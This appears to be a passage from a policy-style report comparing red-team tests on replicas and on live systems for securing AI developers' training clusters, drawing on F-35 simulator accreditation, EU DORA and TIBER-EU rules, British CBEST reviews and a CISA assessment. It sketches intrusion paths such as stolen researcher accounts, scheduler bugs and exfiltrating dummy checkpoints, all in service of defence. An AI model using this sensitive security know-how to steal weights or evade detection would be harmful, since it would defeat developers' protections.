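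Such a copy would be hard to keep accurate. DOT&E's *Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture (JCWA)* describes the programs US Cyber Command is assembling for these forces. These programs change constantly, on different schedules, and test agencies can't keep up, so the services put new features into use without enough testing. Nobody ran an operational test of the whole architecture in fiscal 2025. Anyone maintaining a copy would have to keep up with the same changes. A training cluster's pace of change is closer to that of Cyber Command's software than to that of an old nuclear network.

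### What it took to make a simulator credible

The F-35 fighter shows how much work it can take before an organisation will base a major decision on a replica. The military needed to know how the aircraft would perform against a modern enemy, but its test ranges could not reproduce enough enemy weapons, or ones that were advanced enough. Security concerns also made it hard to fly some of these tests in the open. So the final part of the F-35's initial operational testing took place in the Joint Simulation Environment, where pilots in mock cockpits fight simulated opponents.

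A military simulator has to pass verification, validation and accreditation before its results can count as evidence. Verification checks whether the simulator matches its specification. Validation compares the simulator with measurements of the real system for a stated use. Accreditation is a responsible authority's formal decision that the simulator is good enough for that use. A simulator can pass verification and still fail validation if its specification was wrong.

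In 2015 the F-35 program office took over development of the simulator from Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's maker, and the schedule then slipped repeatedly, according to DOT&E. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* dates the first open-air trial of the formal test to December 5, 2018. The program also needed 64 trials in the simulator. In its fiscal 2022 report, DOT&E considered the August 2023 target at risk, partly because the three checks might take longer than planned. Pilots completed the last trial on September 21, 2023, more than four and a half years after the first open-air trial. The Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center (AFOTEC), which runs such tests and so relied on the simulator, announced that it had finalised the accreditation. In March 2024 the Pentagon approved full-rate production of the aircraft.

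Engineers validated the simulator by comparing its output with flight-test data, both for individual components and for the whole aircraft. The Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI) developed tools for the comparison, which had to account for flight data being noisier than simulator data. Because of this reliance on flight data, the simulator could not replace live testing. The military also wanted the simulator for battles that it could not stage in the air, so engineers could check the simulator only against easier situations and had to assume that it would remain accurate in harder ones.

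A developer would face both problems. Suppose a replica predicts that defenders will notice a theft after 30 minutes, but in five tests on the live cluster they take 40 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 20. The uncertainty in that average is about 9 minutes (20/√5), so the 10-minute difference could easily be due to chance. Reducing the uncertainty to 2 minutes would take 100 live tests, and a developer willing to run that many would have little need for the replica. Even then, the result would apply only to thefts like those tested, not to an attack that also disabled the monitoring.

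Accreditation also goes out of date as the aircraft's software changes. The trials in 2023 used a model of one version of the software. In August 2024 engineers began adding a model of a later version, which had first flown in December 2021. DOT&E expects accreditation early in fiscal 2027, which begins in October 2026, though another passage in the same report gives the last quarter of that year for the simulator's two sites. The program plans to pay for only two more such models under its current development effort, but DOT&E wants one for every release that adds capabilities.

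On a training cluster, validation that slow would be useless. Even if a developer finished in six weeks, renting the 1,000-accelerator replica would by then have cost $2.5 million, as much as the expected loss from seven or eight live tests. If five relevant settings changed every week, as in the earlier example, the live cluster would also differ from the validated replica in 30 ways. The developer can avoid much of this by validating only what a test needs. To find out who can read the checkpoints, it can export the permissions from both systems and compare them in a day. A replica that passes this check is validated only for questions about access, so the developer still can't rely on it to test detection or recovery.

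The F-35 simulator has the same limitation. Its accreditation for air combat doesn't cover hacking, and DOT&E has asked since fiscal 2022 for it to represent the effects of cyberattacks. For cyber tests on real aircraft, the program has used only permanently grounded F-35s. Engineers also need these for software development, so testers can't do anything very disruptive to them. The program has therefore set aside a retired test aircraft for cyber testing. An AI developer could similarly set aside servers it is about to replace, as long as they have the same firmware as the ones still in use.

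Other military programs are short of credible models. In fiscal 2025 DOT&E rejected one test plan and one overall test strategy because neither had the resources to verify, validate and accredit the models it depended on. DOT&E also warns that rival countries are developing weapons faster than the Pentagon can develop validated models of them. A developer's red team has a similar problem, because hackers' methods may change before anyone has built them into a replica.

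### How far the comparison holds

Most of the detailed evidence is secret. DOT&E writes a classified report on each assessment of a command or service and describes the results only in general terms in its public reports. When the office says that long-running red teams found serious vulnerabilities, outsiders can't tell how many there were, what an enemy could have done with them or whether a better short exercise would have found them too. The public evidence suggests that extra time helps, but it isn't detailed enough to estimate how much.

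DOT&E also has a stake in the answer. Its job is to argue for realistic testing, and it developed and promoted the long-running red teams it praises. Its judgement about ranges therefore deserves somewhat more weight, since it involves conceding that live tests can't do everything. But the office isn't neutral about ranges either, because it has paid for range environments and regularly asks for more.

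Military networks are also more varied than one training cluster. They connect headquarters, ships and bases around the world, under many commanders and with equipment of very different ages. A patient intruder can find far more forgotten connections there than in a cluster that one company built in a few years. A long-running team might therefore run out of new discoveries sooner on the cluster. But the cluster changes every day and is connected to the company's office network, code repositories and suppliers, so a team that includes these in its search would have much more to look for.

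Military networks and training clusters differ most in the consequences of an accident. A command may have to respond to a real crisis during a test, and a failed network could put lives at risk. As with the rules for industrial plants, a developer that applied the Pentagon's restrictions to its whole cluster would be more cautious than it needs to be. Few commanders could let testers crash a critical system, but between two training runs a developer could let the red team crash the real scheduler and make the staff restore it, with copies of the checkpoints stored out of reach.

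## Why do some authorities insist on testing live systems?

American commanders can limit how far a red team goes on their networks. EU law, by contrast, requires large banks to let a red team attack the live systems that handle their customers' money, and a test on a copy doesn't meet this requirement.

EU lawmakers modelled these tests on a framework published by the European Central Bank (ECB). The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) explains that ordinary penetration tests, which often look for flaws in one system at a time, don't assess a full attack on an organisation's people, procedures and technology. A replica has the technology, but it has the people and procedures only if somebody brings them in.

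### The European rule

Article 26 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a 2022 EU law on the computer systems of financial firms, requires selected firms to undergo "threat-led penetration testing" at least every three years "on live production systems" that support their critical or important functions (unofficial copy on Springlex, 2022). Threat-led means that the testers imitate the groups most likely to attack that firm. A supervisor can ask for tests more or less often.

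*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) contains the technical standards. It covers the most important banks, clearing houses, large payment companies and the biggest stock exchanges and insurers, unless the authority decides that a test isn't justified for a particular firm. According to *DORA*, a page from the Austrian financial regulator (FMA), other firms must also test their systems, but not in this way. The ECB is the responsible authority for the largest banks and issued the *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) to help them comply.

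### One test, from notification to repairs

A test begins with a letter from the authority. The bank has three months to appoint someone to lead the test and choose a code name, and six months to settle the scope, which its board must approve. A small control team inside the bank runs the test. Normally the bank's defenders don't know about it, and the only people who do are the control team, the board, the testers, the authority and the company that supplies intelligence about attackers.

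The scope lists the bank's essential functions and the systems that support them. Each system has at least one "flag", an objective for the red team, such as reaching certain data. Testers may use any of the bank's other systems to get in. Before they start, the bank has to make sure that it has backups and can restore the systems in scope.

The intelligence company then spends about four weeks studying the bank and its likely attackers. The head of the control team picks at least three attack scenarios, one of which may involve an invented threat. An external red team needs a manager with five years' experience, two testers with at least two years each, and insurance that covers its mistakes.

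The attack lasts at least 12 weeks, and the testers report their progress every week. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a password or access to an internal network. As in the military tests, this saves time but leaves part of the attack path untested.

Testers may not do several things that real criminals do. The Commission forbids them to destroy equipment without permission, change data in an uncontrolled way, deliberately interrupt a critical function or go outside the test's scope. The ECB also forbids blackmail, threats and bribery.

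A defender who notices the attack has good reason to treat it as real. The control team must be told of any detection, and it steps in before anyone calls the police or an outside response team. It then plans with the testers how to continue in secret, and the authority's test managers must approve the plan. This arrangement might have helped OpenAI in June 2026, when responders attributed suspicious scanning to an evaluation they knew about. Under the European rules, the responders wouldn't have known of any test, and a control team could have asked the testers whether the scanning was theirs.

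The ECB lets the control team halt a test at any time if the team fears damage. If the test can't otherwise continue, the authority may approve a limited exercise in which testers and defenders cooperate. In one version, "catch and release", the defenders catch the testers and then let them continue. Those days still count towards the 12-week minimum, so a bank can meet it even if part of its test wasn't secret.

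When the attack phase ends, the control team tells the defenders what happened. The testers have four weeks to write their report. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, the defenders write their own, and the two sides replay the attack step by step. They also try some of what the testers couldn't test before. The testers remove their tools and delete the passwords they stole.

Once the authority has checked both reports, the bank has eight weeks to submit a summary and a repair plan, which must give the root cause of each weakness and name who will fix it. The process from the first letter to the plan can take about 14 months, plus the time the authority needs for its checks. The authority signs an attestation confirming only that the test followed the rules. The bank does not pass or fail, so even one with very weak defences could get an attestation.

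### What British tests have found

Britain has a similar programme called CBEST, which turned ten in 2024, according to the Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024). The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) draws on 13 assessments of banks, insurers and other financial companies, all in "live" corporate environments. The testers succeeded with 469 tactics, or about 36 per assessment.

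A good replica would also show some of the weaknesses the testers exploited, such as missing security updates, weak passwords and administrator accounts with more rights than they needed. But the testers also found firms that didn't properly separate their development systems from the live ones. A replica of only the live systems would have missed that, because it wouldn't include the development systems.

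Other weaknesses depended on the staff. At some firms, helpdesk workers did little or nothing to check who was asking for help, so an attacker could pose as an employee. Users kept passwords in spreadsheets and open shared folders. Poorly tuned monitoring systems made some firms less able to notice an attack in its early stages. The same firms had rated their own use of intelligence about attackers, and their scores beat their targets in every category. A firm can be good at studying attackers and bad at spotting them on its network, which suggests why a regulator might want more than a questionnaire.

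The Bank doesn't say how many of the 13 firms had each weakness, or how often defenders caught the red team. It also gives no figures on disruption caused by the tests, which an AI developer would particularly want. Even if none of the 13 tests had interrupted anything, the true rate of interruptions could be as high as one in five tests, at the 95% confidence level. Regulators would have to pool many years of results to show that such tests are safe.

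### Five months unnoticed at a federal agency

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has described a single live test in much more detail. CISA (2024) released its advisory together with the organisation it had tested, an unnamed large federal civilian body. The agency has legal authority to look for weaknesses in the networks of such bodies without warning them. In this type of assessment, called SILENTSHIELD, its red team first imitates a foreign state's hackers and then helps the defenders learn from what they missed.

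The assessment took about eight months in 2023. For the first five, only a few trusted people inside the organisation knew about it. The red team got into one part of the network through a web server that lacked a security update, and into the office network through a malicious email. It took control of the entire office network and used it to enter an outside partner's network. It then switched to a wider range of tools, often ones that less skilled attackers use, to get the defenders' attention.

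CISA reports that the defenders didn't detect the red team during these five months, although several people and programs did notice something. Security software caught and isolated some of the team's tools, including the one in the original email, but the defenders' daily routine didn't always include reading its alerts. System administrators spent weeks looking into strange activity, but the security staff never heard about it.

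The red team had told its contacts about the missing update soon after getting in, but the organisation took more than two weeks to install it and didn't thoroughly investigate the affected servers. On another occasion, a bug in one of the red team's tools sent 8 GB of traffic across the network in an afternoon without setting off an alarm.

Nobody at the organisation monitored DNS lookups, which computers use to find internet addresses and intruders can use to carry messages. The defenders believed their parent organisation was doing it. They also kept logs for only 60 to 90 days, so when CISA told them about the intrusion after five months, records of the first two or three months would normally have been gone.

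A replica could have shown some of this.

| What went wrong | Could a replica have shown it? |
|---|---|
| The web server lacked an update | Yes, if it ran the same software version |
| Staff took over two weeks to install the update | No |
| A former employee had left a file of privileged passwords on a shared drive | Only if the builders copied the contents of the file |
| 8 GB of odd traffic raised no alarm | Perhaps, with the same detection rules and similar background traffic |
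| Defenders didn't always read alerts | No |
| Logs went back only 60 to 90 days | Yes, if it copied the settings |
| Defenders believed that their parent organisation was monitoring DNS | No |
| Administrators didn't tell the security staff about their investigation | No |
| An intruder could reach a partner's network | Only if the partner allowed someone to copy its systems |

A replica carefully built with the empty files and dummy passwords recommended earlier would not have the weakness that the password file creates on the live system.

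A "no" in the table doesn't always mean somebody has to attack the live system. An auditor could have asked both organisations who was monitoring DNS and checked how long recent updates took to install. But auditors only find what they think to ask about. CISA notes that assessments and audits rarely examine routes between organisations, partly because of legal agreements and questions about who owns which network.

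The defenders also wanted to take servers offline to copy their disks as evidence, but the organisation had no procedure for doing this without disrupting its work. On a replica, they would have turned the servers off and copied the disks without discovering the problem. A developer might discover that it lacks such a procedure during a real theft, when its defenders ask to remove a storage server from a training run.

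SILENTSHIELD was a single test of one organisation, so the advisory doesn't show how common such failures are. Its findings are consistent with those of the long military tests, in which red teams also went unnoticed.

### Why defenders behave differently in an exercise

The Commission insists on secrecy because security staff who knew about a test would probably be more alert than usual, which would change the result. This is plausible, but the regulation gives no measurements to support it. The SILENTSHIELD assessment can't confirm it either. Response times measurably improved after CISA told the defenders about the intrusion, but by then the red team was also coaching them.

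The effect could be large. The alert in the earlier example goes off in 90% of monitoring periods with an intrusion and 5% of those without. If an intruder is present in one period out of 1,000, the probability that an alert is real is only 1.8%, by Bayes' rule. Defenders at a range who think the red team is active half the time should put that probability at 95%.

Whether they should act also depends on what a mistake would cost. Let P be the probability of an intrusion, L the loss that quick action would prevent, and C the cost of acting on a false alarm. Acting is worth it if

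P × L > (1 − P) × C, which is the same as P > C / (C + L)

On the hypothetical cluster of 100,000 accelerators, a one-day shutdown costs $6 million. If stopping a theft saves $100 million, defenders should shut the cluster down only when P, the probability that a theft is really happening, is above 5.7%. A needless shutdown of a replica costs almost nothing, so defenders may as well shut it down at the first alert.

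| | Ordinary day on the live cluster | Announced exercise on a replica |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the alert is real | 1.8% | 95% |
| Probability that justifies a shutdown | 5.7% | About 0% |
| Sensible decision | Keep running | Shut down |

On these numbers, the defenders of the live cluster are right to leave it running, even though this will sometimes let a thief get away. Either difference between the columns is enough to change the decision. A surprise exercise on a replica removes the false expectation, but shutting down is still free. In an announced test on the live cluster, shutting down is expensive, but the defenders are nearly sure that the alert is real.

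Defenders usually have less disruptive options than a shutdown. They can phone the researcher whose account is behaving oddly, which makes sense at a much lower probability of an attack. But a phone call takes time, and on an ordinary day they have other work. If 400 alerts arrive during a shift and the team checks 40 at random, each alert has a 10% chance of being checked. If an attack sets off five alerts, there is a 41% chance that the team will check at least one. In an exercise with only 40 alerts, the team can check them all. Real teams start with the alerts that look serious, which helps them catch clumsy attackers but not those who imitate routine administration.

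An organiser can make an exercise more realistic by giving the defenders their usual work to do at the same time and deducting points for false alarms. But losing points is much less unpleasant than having to tell the head of research that a false alarm stopped the company's biggest training run.

Another problem, which also affects live tests, is that defenders can get used to their testers' methods. The defenders in the SILENTSHIELD assessment were used to catching their organisation's own red team, which relied on particular techniques. CISA's team used different ones and got past nearly all of their detection rules. The Bank of England encourages firms to hire a different company for each test, partly to vary the methods. If a developer's employees attack the same replica every few months, the results may mostly reflect how well its defenders know those employees' methods.

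Even a secret test on a live system doesn't show everything the staff would do, because the control team steps in when a detection starts to escalate. A bank learns whether its defenders noticed the attack and whom they told, but perhaps not whether a senior manager would have disconnected the payment system. On a training cluster, the control team would probably step in just before somebody had to decide whether to stop the run.

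### Banks are better prepared for accidents

The ECB designed its framework for important institutions with mature computer systems, and the Commission says that these tests are justified only for some firms because they are complex and risky. A large bank has to keep payments going through fires and power cuts, so it usually has a second data centre and staff who practise switching to it. An AI developer is unlikely to have a spare cluster for its largest training run.

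But a bank also has more to lose from an interruption. The Commission makes the control team consider what the test could do to the financial system as a whole, because an outage at one bank can delay payments at others. If a training run stops for an hour, the developer loses $250,000 in the earlier example, and probably nobody outside the company notices. European regulators accept some risk of "unexpected system crashes" in systems that millions of people use, so the risk of a stoppage alone seems a weak reason to rule out testing during a training run.

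The risk of corrupting data is a better reason for caution. A bank compares its records with those of other banks, and customers complain when money goes missing, so somebody will probably notice an altered payment. A developer has no comparable second set of records to check a model's weights against. The Commission's ban on uncontrolled changes to data therefore makes even more sense on a training cluster than at a bank, but it also means a live test can't show how well the developer would recover from sabotage.

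The three-year interval would be too long for a cluster. If five relevant settings change each week, as in the earlier example, about 780 will have changed by the next test. The old result would by then describe an outdated configuration, as a test on an outdated replica does.

### Do live tests prevent breaches?

The Bank of England calls CBEST "a highly effective regulatory assessment tool". The weaknesses listed in its 2025 review are good evidence that the tests uncover flaws, but the review doesn't compare breaches at tested and untested firms. The Bank runs the programme, so, like the Pentagon's test office, it has an interest in praising its own work.

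The same problems recur from one review to the next. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023) said that its findings "again" showed the importance of basic security practices, and the 2025 review still describes some of the gaps as foundational. Firms may not be fixing what the tests reveal, or the red teams may have tested different firms each time, in which case the earlier ones may have improved a great deal. The reviews don't follow individual firms from one test to the next, so they don't show which explanation is right.

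Better evidence would take a long time to collect. Suppose 5% of untested banks have a serious breach each year and testing halves this to 2.5%. To detect that difference at the usual 5% significance level with 80% power, a researcher would need about 900 bank-years of data (one bank observed for one year is one bank-year) each from tested and untested banks. If each test counts for the three years until the next one, each year's 13 tests provide 39 bank-years. The study would take about 23 years, even if the researcher could find enough similar banks that regulators had chosen not to test.

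The ECB's *TIBER-EU* (2025) guidance on summary reports says that each report must list the flags that the red team captured, the flags it missed and any detections by the defenders. Regulators will therefore know how often defenders notice an attack that nobody warned them about. If the authorities published the totals without naming any banks, AI developers could compare them with the detection rates from their own exercises on replicas.

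## What does a test result prove about the real cluster?

A bank that tests its live systems doesn't have to ask whether the result also holds for another system. Some US authorities avoid the question the same way. *Conducting Penetration Test Exercises* (2024), a guide from the US General Services Administration, has called for tests on production systems since a 2012 revision, so that they reflect the risks of the system under review. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US agencies, also calls for all tests to take place in production rather than staging, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Your Guide to FedRAMP Pen Test Guidance 3.0*.

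An AI developer that attacks a replica can work out what the result means for the live cluster much more easily if the attack succeeded.

### When the attack succeeds

A successful attack on a replica proves that the replica has an attack path. To find out whether the live cluster has the same path, the testers list every condition the attack relied on and check the live cluster for each one.

Suppose the red team uses the stolen researcher's account and the scheduler bug to copy a dummy checkpoint out of the replica. The attack worked because five things were true:

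- The account could log in with only a password.
- The scheduler was a version with the bug.
- A certain scheduler setting was on.
- The scheduler's own rights covered the checkpoint folder.
- The data-transfer node accepted connections to unknown addresses.

Staff can check all five conditions on the live cluster by reading its settings, without exploiting the bug. If all five hold, the attack would probably work there too. Some doubt remains because the attack may have relied on something nobody listed, such as the options used to compile the scheduler.

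Even if one condition doesn't hold, the developer still has a reason to act. For example, the live data-transfer node may block transfers to unknown addresses, but an intruder might be able to send the checkpoint to an allowed one. An engineer could also relax the rule later, which would complete the attack path.

Repairing the path a red team found doesn't make the cluster safe, because red teams seldom look for every path. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, a 2018 report by the US Government Accountability Office, found that testers with limited time look for the easiest or most effective way in and leave other vulnerabilities undiscovered.

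### When the attack fails

A failed attack gives staff no list of conditions to check. Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that people can observe that a system is insecure but never that it is secure, because a successful attack may not have happened yet. Herley used a six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this doesn't prove that the password is safe, because somebody could still guess it.

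This argument is about certainty over an unlimited period, so a developer can still learn something from a failed attack by asking a narrower question. Herley accepts that people can observe whether a system meets a defined goal. Staff can therefore check the claim that no researcher's account could read the checkpoints on October 1, but not the claim that the checkpoints are secure, since an attacker may use a method that the goals didn't cover.

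Herley also points out that a new attack can justify adding a defence, but no observation can show that a defence is unnecessary. Testers can partly overcome this limit on a replica by switching off one defence at a time and repeating a particular attack to see which defence stopped it. Doing this on the live cluster would be reckless. The result applies only to that attack, so it doesn't prove that the developer can do without the other defences.

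A failed attack on the live cluster may mean that no attack path exists, that the team missed one, or that the rules of engagement barred the team from using one. On a replica, the team may also have failed because the builders never copied the path.

### How often a replica contains the path

Suppose an attack path depends on k conditions, and the replica reproduces each independently with probability f. The probability that the replica contains the whole path is f^k. With ten conditions and a 95% chance of reproducing each, that is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the replica would lack about four in ten such paths.

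| Chance of copying each condition | Path with 5 conditions | Path with 10 conditions | Path with 20 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |

The assumption of independence is doubtful because copying errors tend to occur together. If the builders use an outdated export from the identity system, they may get several conditions wrong at once. With the same 95% average, the replica could contain the path anywhere from 50% of the time, if no two errors ever coincide, to 95% of the time, if the ten conditions are always all right or all wrong together.

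When copying errors occur together, any single attack path is more likely to survive in the replica, but the errors can also remove many related paths at once. For example, a replica built from an outdated export lacks every path that depends on the missing accounts, so trying many different attacks on it won't reveal those paths.

Some conditions, such as a forgotten permission, are also harder to copy than others. Suppose the replica reproduces each of nine conditions with a probability of 99% and the tenth with a probability of only 30%. It then contains the path 27% of the time. Using the average probability of 92% for all ten conditions would overestimate this at 44%.

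### What a test without findings leaves open

The value of a failed attack can be worked out with Bayes' rule. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the live cluster has an exploitable path, and let d be the probability that the test would find an existing path. If the team finds nothing, the probability that a path exists is

P = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose p is 50%, and a team that is free to attack finds an existing path 70% of the time. If the replica contains 60% of the live cluster's paths, a test on it has a 42% chance of finding an existing path (0.7 × 0.6). If the rules of engagement let the team try only half of the paths on the live cluster, a test there has a 35% chance (0.7 × 0.5).

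| Test | Chance of finding an existing path | Chance that a path exists if the team finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted test on the live cluster | 35% | 39% |
| Replica | 42% | 37% |
| Replica and restricted live test | 62% | 27% |
| Unrestricted test on the live cluster | 70% | 23% |

Finding nothing in either the replica or the restricted live test does not lower the original 50% chance that a path exists by much, and the difference between the two results is small. The replica does better here only because it contains more of the paths than the live test's rules allow testers to try. If drift lowers the chance of copying each of ten conditions from 95% to 90%, the share of paths in the replica falls from 60% to 35%. A replica test without findings then leaves a 43% chance that a path exists, which is worse than the restricted live test. If the replica still contains 60% of the paths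 but the developer tightens the rules until testers can try only a fifth of the paths on the live system, a live test without findings leaves a 46% chance.

Longer attack paths also favour the live test, because a replica is less likely to reproduce every condition they need. If it has a 95% chance of copying each condition, it will contain more than half of the paths with 13 conditions but fewer than half of those with 14. However, a longer attack is more likely to include a step that the rules forbid, so a live test may also cover a smaller share of these paths.

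More testing on the same replica can reduce the risk only so far. Even if a team found every path in the replica, there would still be a 29% chance that the live cluster had another. An ordinary team that tested both the replica and the live cluster would leave a slightly smaller chance of a missed path, 27%.

That 27% depends on the two tests missing paths independently, which is optimistic if the same people carry out both. If 30% of paths are beyond the team's skill in either test, the figure rises to 31%. If the rules also limit the live test to paths that the replica already contains, the live test adds nothing and the figure is 37%.

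The starting probability matters even more. GAO found that between 2012 and 2017, testers routinely found vulnerabilities that threatened the mission in nearly all the US weapon systems under development. If a developer starts from 90% instead of 50%, a replica test without findings lowers the probability only to 84%, and an unrestricted live test without findings lowers it to 73%. The Pentagon paid little attention to the security of weapon systems before 2014, so a new cluster built by a careful company may deserve a lower starting figure, but a developer that chooses one is relying on its own opinion of its defences.

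The example also assumes that the replica has no false paths, meaning paths that the live cluster lacks. Suppose instead that the team has a 10% chance of getting in through a false path, independent of whether the live cluster has a path. A successful attack on the replica then raises the chance that the live cluster has a path from 50% to 83%, and the list of conditions can settle much of the remaining doubt. The figures for a test without findings don't change.

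### Comparing the two systems

These calculations depend on how closely the replica matches the live cluster, and security researchers have few established ways to estimate that. Webb, Wu and colleagues, in *Verifying the Usefulness of Experimental Data from Virtual Test Beds*, contrast emulated networks with nuclear weapons and aerospace, where engineers have well-developed methods for checking models. *Evaluating Emulation-based Models of Distributed Computing Systems* (2017), from Sandia National Laboratories, recommends evaluating each use of an emulated network separately. The standard is highest when people use the network to predict something about the real world, as a red team does.

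In an unusually careful comparison, Sandia and Texas A&M University ran the same experiment on two emulated power-grid networks (Tarman, Rollins and colleagues, 2021, *Comparing reproduced cyber experimentation studies across different emulation testbeds*). An attacker scanned 24 substation devices to see which would accept a connection, while detection software watched for the scan. Both groups used the same software versions, and Sandia had shared its configuration files, but Texas A&M still had to ask for missing details, including which devices accepted connections and the exact rule for dropping packets. The groups also had to restart the detection software between runs, because leftover traffic from one run could change the timing of alerts in the next.

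In *Validating an emulation-based cybersecurity model with a physical testbed*, Huang, Wlazlo and colleagues (2023) then replaced four of the 24 emulated devices at Texas A&M with real industrial equipment. They ran each version of the scan 1,000 times and compared both the averages and the full spread of results with Sandia's, second by second. When they removed all randomness, the numbers of devices discovered matched exactly. With random scan orders and lost packets, the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

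The real equipment initially blocked the scan, however, because it accepted connections only from the control centre's controller. To get these results, the researchers had to add the attacker's computer to the list of approved machines. A real intruder would have had to impersonate the controller, a step the emulated network didn't require. The emulated network therefore contained an easier attack path than the equipment it represented, and the close match came after the researchers had removed that difference.

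Another discrepancy arose because a switch was set to copy each packet to the detection software twice, once on the way in and once on the way out, which doubled the alerts. A developer that compared alert counts without noticing such a setting could conclude that one of its systems detected attacks twice as well as the other.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the emulation is close enough to the hardware, but that conclusion covers only one kind of scan, and the hardware was a laboratory test bed, not a working power grid. Their statistical method also needs many runs to detect small differences. With 1,000 runs on each side, it detects a gap of more than about 6 percentage points between the two sets of results, but with ten runs on each side, the gap must exceed about 60 points.

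### Paired checks on a training cluster

A developer can use the same idea on a smaller scale by trying a few harmless actions on both the replica and the live cluster. Staff record whether each system allowed the action, which machines it passed through, whether it set off an alert and how long people took to respond. Some invented results show what the developer might learn.

| Action | Replica | Live cluster | What follows |
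|---|---|---|---|
| Log in with a test account | Allowed | Allowed | The systems match |
| Open a dummy checkpoint in another team's folder | Refused | Allowed | The replica lacks a path, so a failed theft there is weak evidence |
| Send a 10 GB dummy file to an approved outside address | Alert after 2 minutes | No alert | The replica overstates detection |
| Enter a wrong password five times | Alert after 1 minute, reply after 5 | Alert after 1 minute, reply after 50 | The alerts match, but the staff's response doesn't |

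The developer should report the matches as well as the discrepancies, because a reader needs both to estimate f. If staff check 59 randomly chosen conditions and all of them match, they can be 95% confident that the replica reproduces at least 95% of conditions. To be equally confident that it reproduces at least 99%, they need 299 matches with no discrepancies.

Staff have to draw the sample from the live cluster, because the builders' list of settings leaves out any permission the builders didn't know about. Software can compare thousands of permissions, but checks of how staff respond are harder to repeat, since analysts who receive the same odd request every morning will soon recognise it.

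A match also doesn't guarantee that the replica will behave like the live cluster in a real attack. Arrieta cites a study of driver-assistance software in which the same digital twin gave different results for the same scenario in two simulators. Developers may need to repeat important tests on a replica built with different virtualisation software, to check that the first replica's software didn't cause the result.

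### Components, reachability, detection and recovery

If testers exploit a flaw in the scheduler on a test bed, the developer can assume that every live server with the same program and settings has the flaw. If they fail, the developer learns only that those testers didn't find a flaw with the methods they tried. Neither result shows whether an intruder could reach the scheduler on the live cluster.

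To show that an intruder can reach the checkpoints, the developer needs only one successful attack, followed by the check of conditions on the live cluster. To support the claim that an intruder can't reach them, it needs the probabilities worked out above. Reading the live cluster's permissions and firewall rules can strengthen that claim without any attack, but it won't reveal an unknown flaw that lets an intruder bypass them.

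A single test proves little about how often defenders detect attacks, whether they catch the red team or miss it. At the 95% confidence level, one catch in one test rules out only detection rates below 5%. Three catches in three tests rule out rates below 37%, and ten in ten rule out rates below 74%. A developer can easily repeat an attack ten times on a replica, but the defenders will expect the later attacks.

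The word "detected" can also mean several different things. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (Le, 2026), a review of 151 works, recommends distinguishing whether a system logged an attack, whether software recognised it, whether an alert reached an analyst and whether anybody acted. GAO describes tests in which detection or response failed at different points in this sequence. Some systems logged the testers' activity, but operators didn't read the logs. One intrusion detection system correctly identified the testers, but its warning was always red, so operators had stopped paying attention to it. In another test, the testers rebooted a system and the operators suspected nothing, because unexplained crashes were normal there, as they are on a large training cluster.

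If the logs record 40% of a red team's actions and the detection software recognises 75% of those, the software detects 30% of the actions. A report that gives only the 75% would make the defences look better than they are, because it leaves out the 60% of actions that were never logged. Testers can measure both the logging rate and the recognition rate on a good replica, but not the share of alerts that analysts act on during their normal work.

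Testers can still study the response to an attack that the defenders missed. GAO reports that when nobody noticed a test team, the team told the operators and then observed their response. In one case, the operators needed outside help to restore the system. A developer that does this should report both that the defenders missed the attack and that they recovered after a warning, because a real thief wouldn't warn them.

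A successful recovery test on a replica shows only that the procedure can work at the replica's size. A failed test is often more useful. If the instructions leave out a password or the backups lack a file, recovery will probably fail on the live cluster for the same reason, and staff can check for the same omission there without taking anything offline.

### What a test report should disclose

Le rates the evidence for applying test-bed results to production systems as "Limited", because researchers seldom describe fidelity in terms that anyone could disprove. An auditor can check a claim that the replica contained every account and group on the live cluster on September 1, which makes it much more useful to an outsider than the label "high-fidelity".

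Le found no reporting standard for test beds, but did not search for one systematically. The rating is one reviewer's judgement, and Le admits leaving out the full record of the review's searches, which the review's own rule requires. The advice is still sensible, and the worked example shows which facts an outsider would need.

| What the report should disclose | What an outsider can judge from it |
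|---|---|
| When the builders copied the live settings, and when the test took place | How much the two systems may have drifted apart |
| The results of all paired checks, and any parts the replica left out | The share of live attack paths that the replica contains |
| The systems and methods that the rules excluded | The share of paths that a live test left open |
| The team's experience, its time and any passwords or information it received | The chance that it would find an existing path |
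| Who knew about the test, and from what date | Whether the defenders behaved as they would on an ordinary day |
| What the team tried without success, and what it never tried | Whether "no finding" means a failed attack or no attack |
| Which earlier findings staff have repaired | Whether known paths are still open |

GAO's report shows that without these details, the statement that the Pentagon had tested its weapon systems would tell a reader very little. One test team had only 41 hours with a system. Another system used its contractor's corporate network, which the testers were not allowed to attack. A laboratory test had to simulate the links to outside systems. In another case, staff had corrected only one of the 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment, and the new team used the same vulnerabilities to take control of the system.

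People may disagree about what the disclosed facts mean. Some weapons officials told GAO that their tests were unrealistic because testers had received more information than an attacker would have. The test organisations replied that the extra information makes up for real attackers having more time and money than testers. If a developer discloses what its testers received, readers can judge whether that information made the test unrealistic.

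Le also recommends that testers write the attack plan before they start and record the results with instruments independent of the system under test. Writing the plan in advance makes it harder to leave out the attacks that went badly. Independent records matter because an intruder, or a red team acting as one, may switch off the cluster's own logs.

A developer can't publish all of this, since a list of excluded systems and known differences would help a thief. It could show the full report to an auditor or regulator and publish a shorter statement. For example, it could say that five testers spent three weeks on a replica copied from the live cluster ten days earlier, and that 290 of 299 sampled conditions matched. It could add that the team couldn't copy out a dummy checkpoint but didn't test the cloud provider's management network. An outsider who learns only that a red team failed to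 steal the weights can't estimate any of the numbers in the worked example, and has little reason to change their mind about the cluster's security.

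## What is publicly known about how AI developers' clusters are tested?

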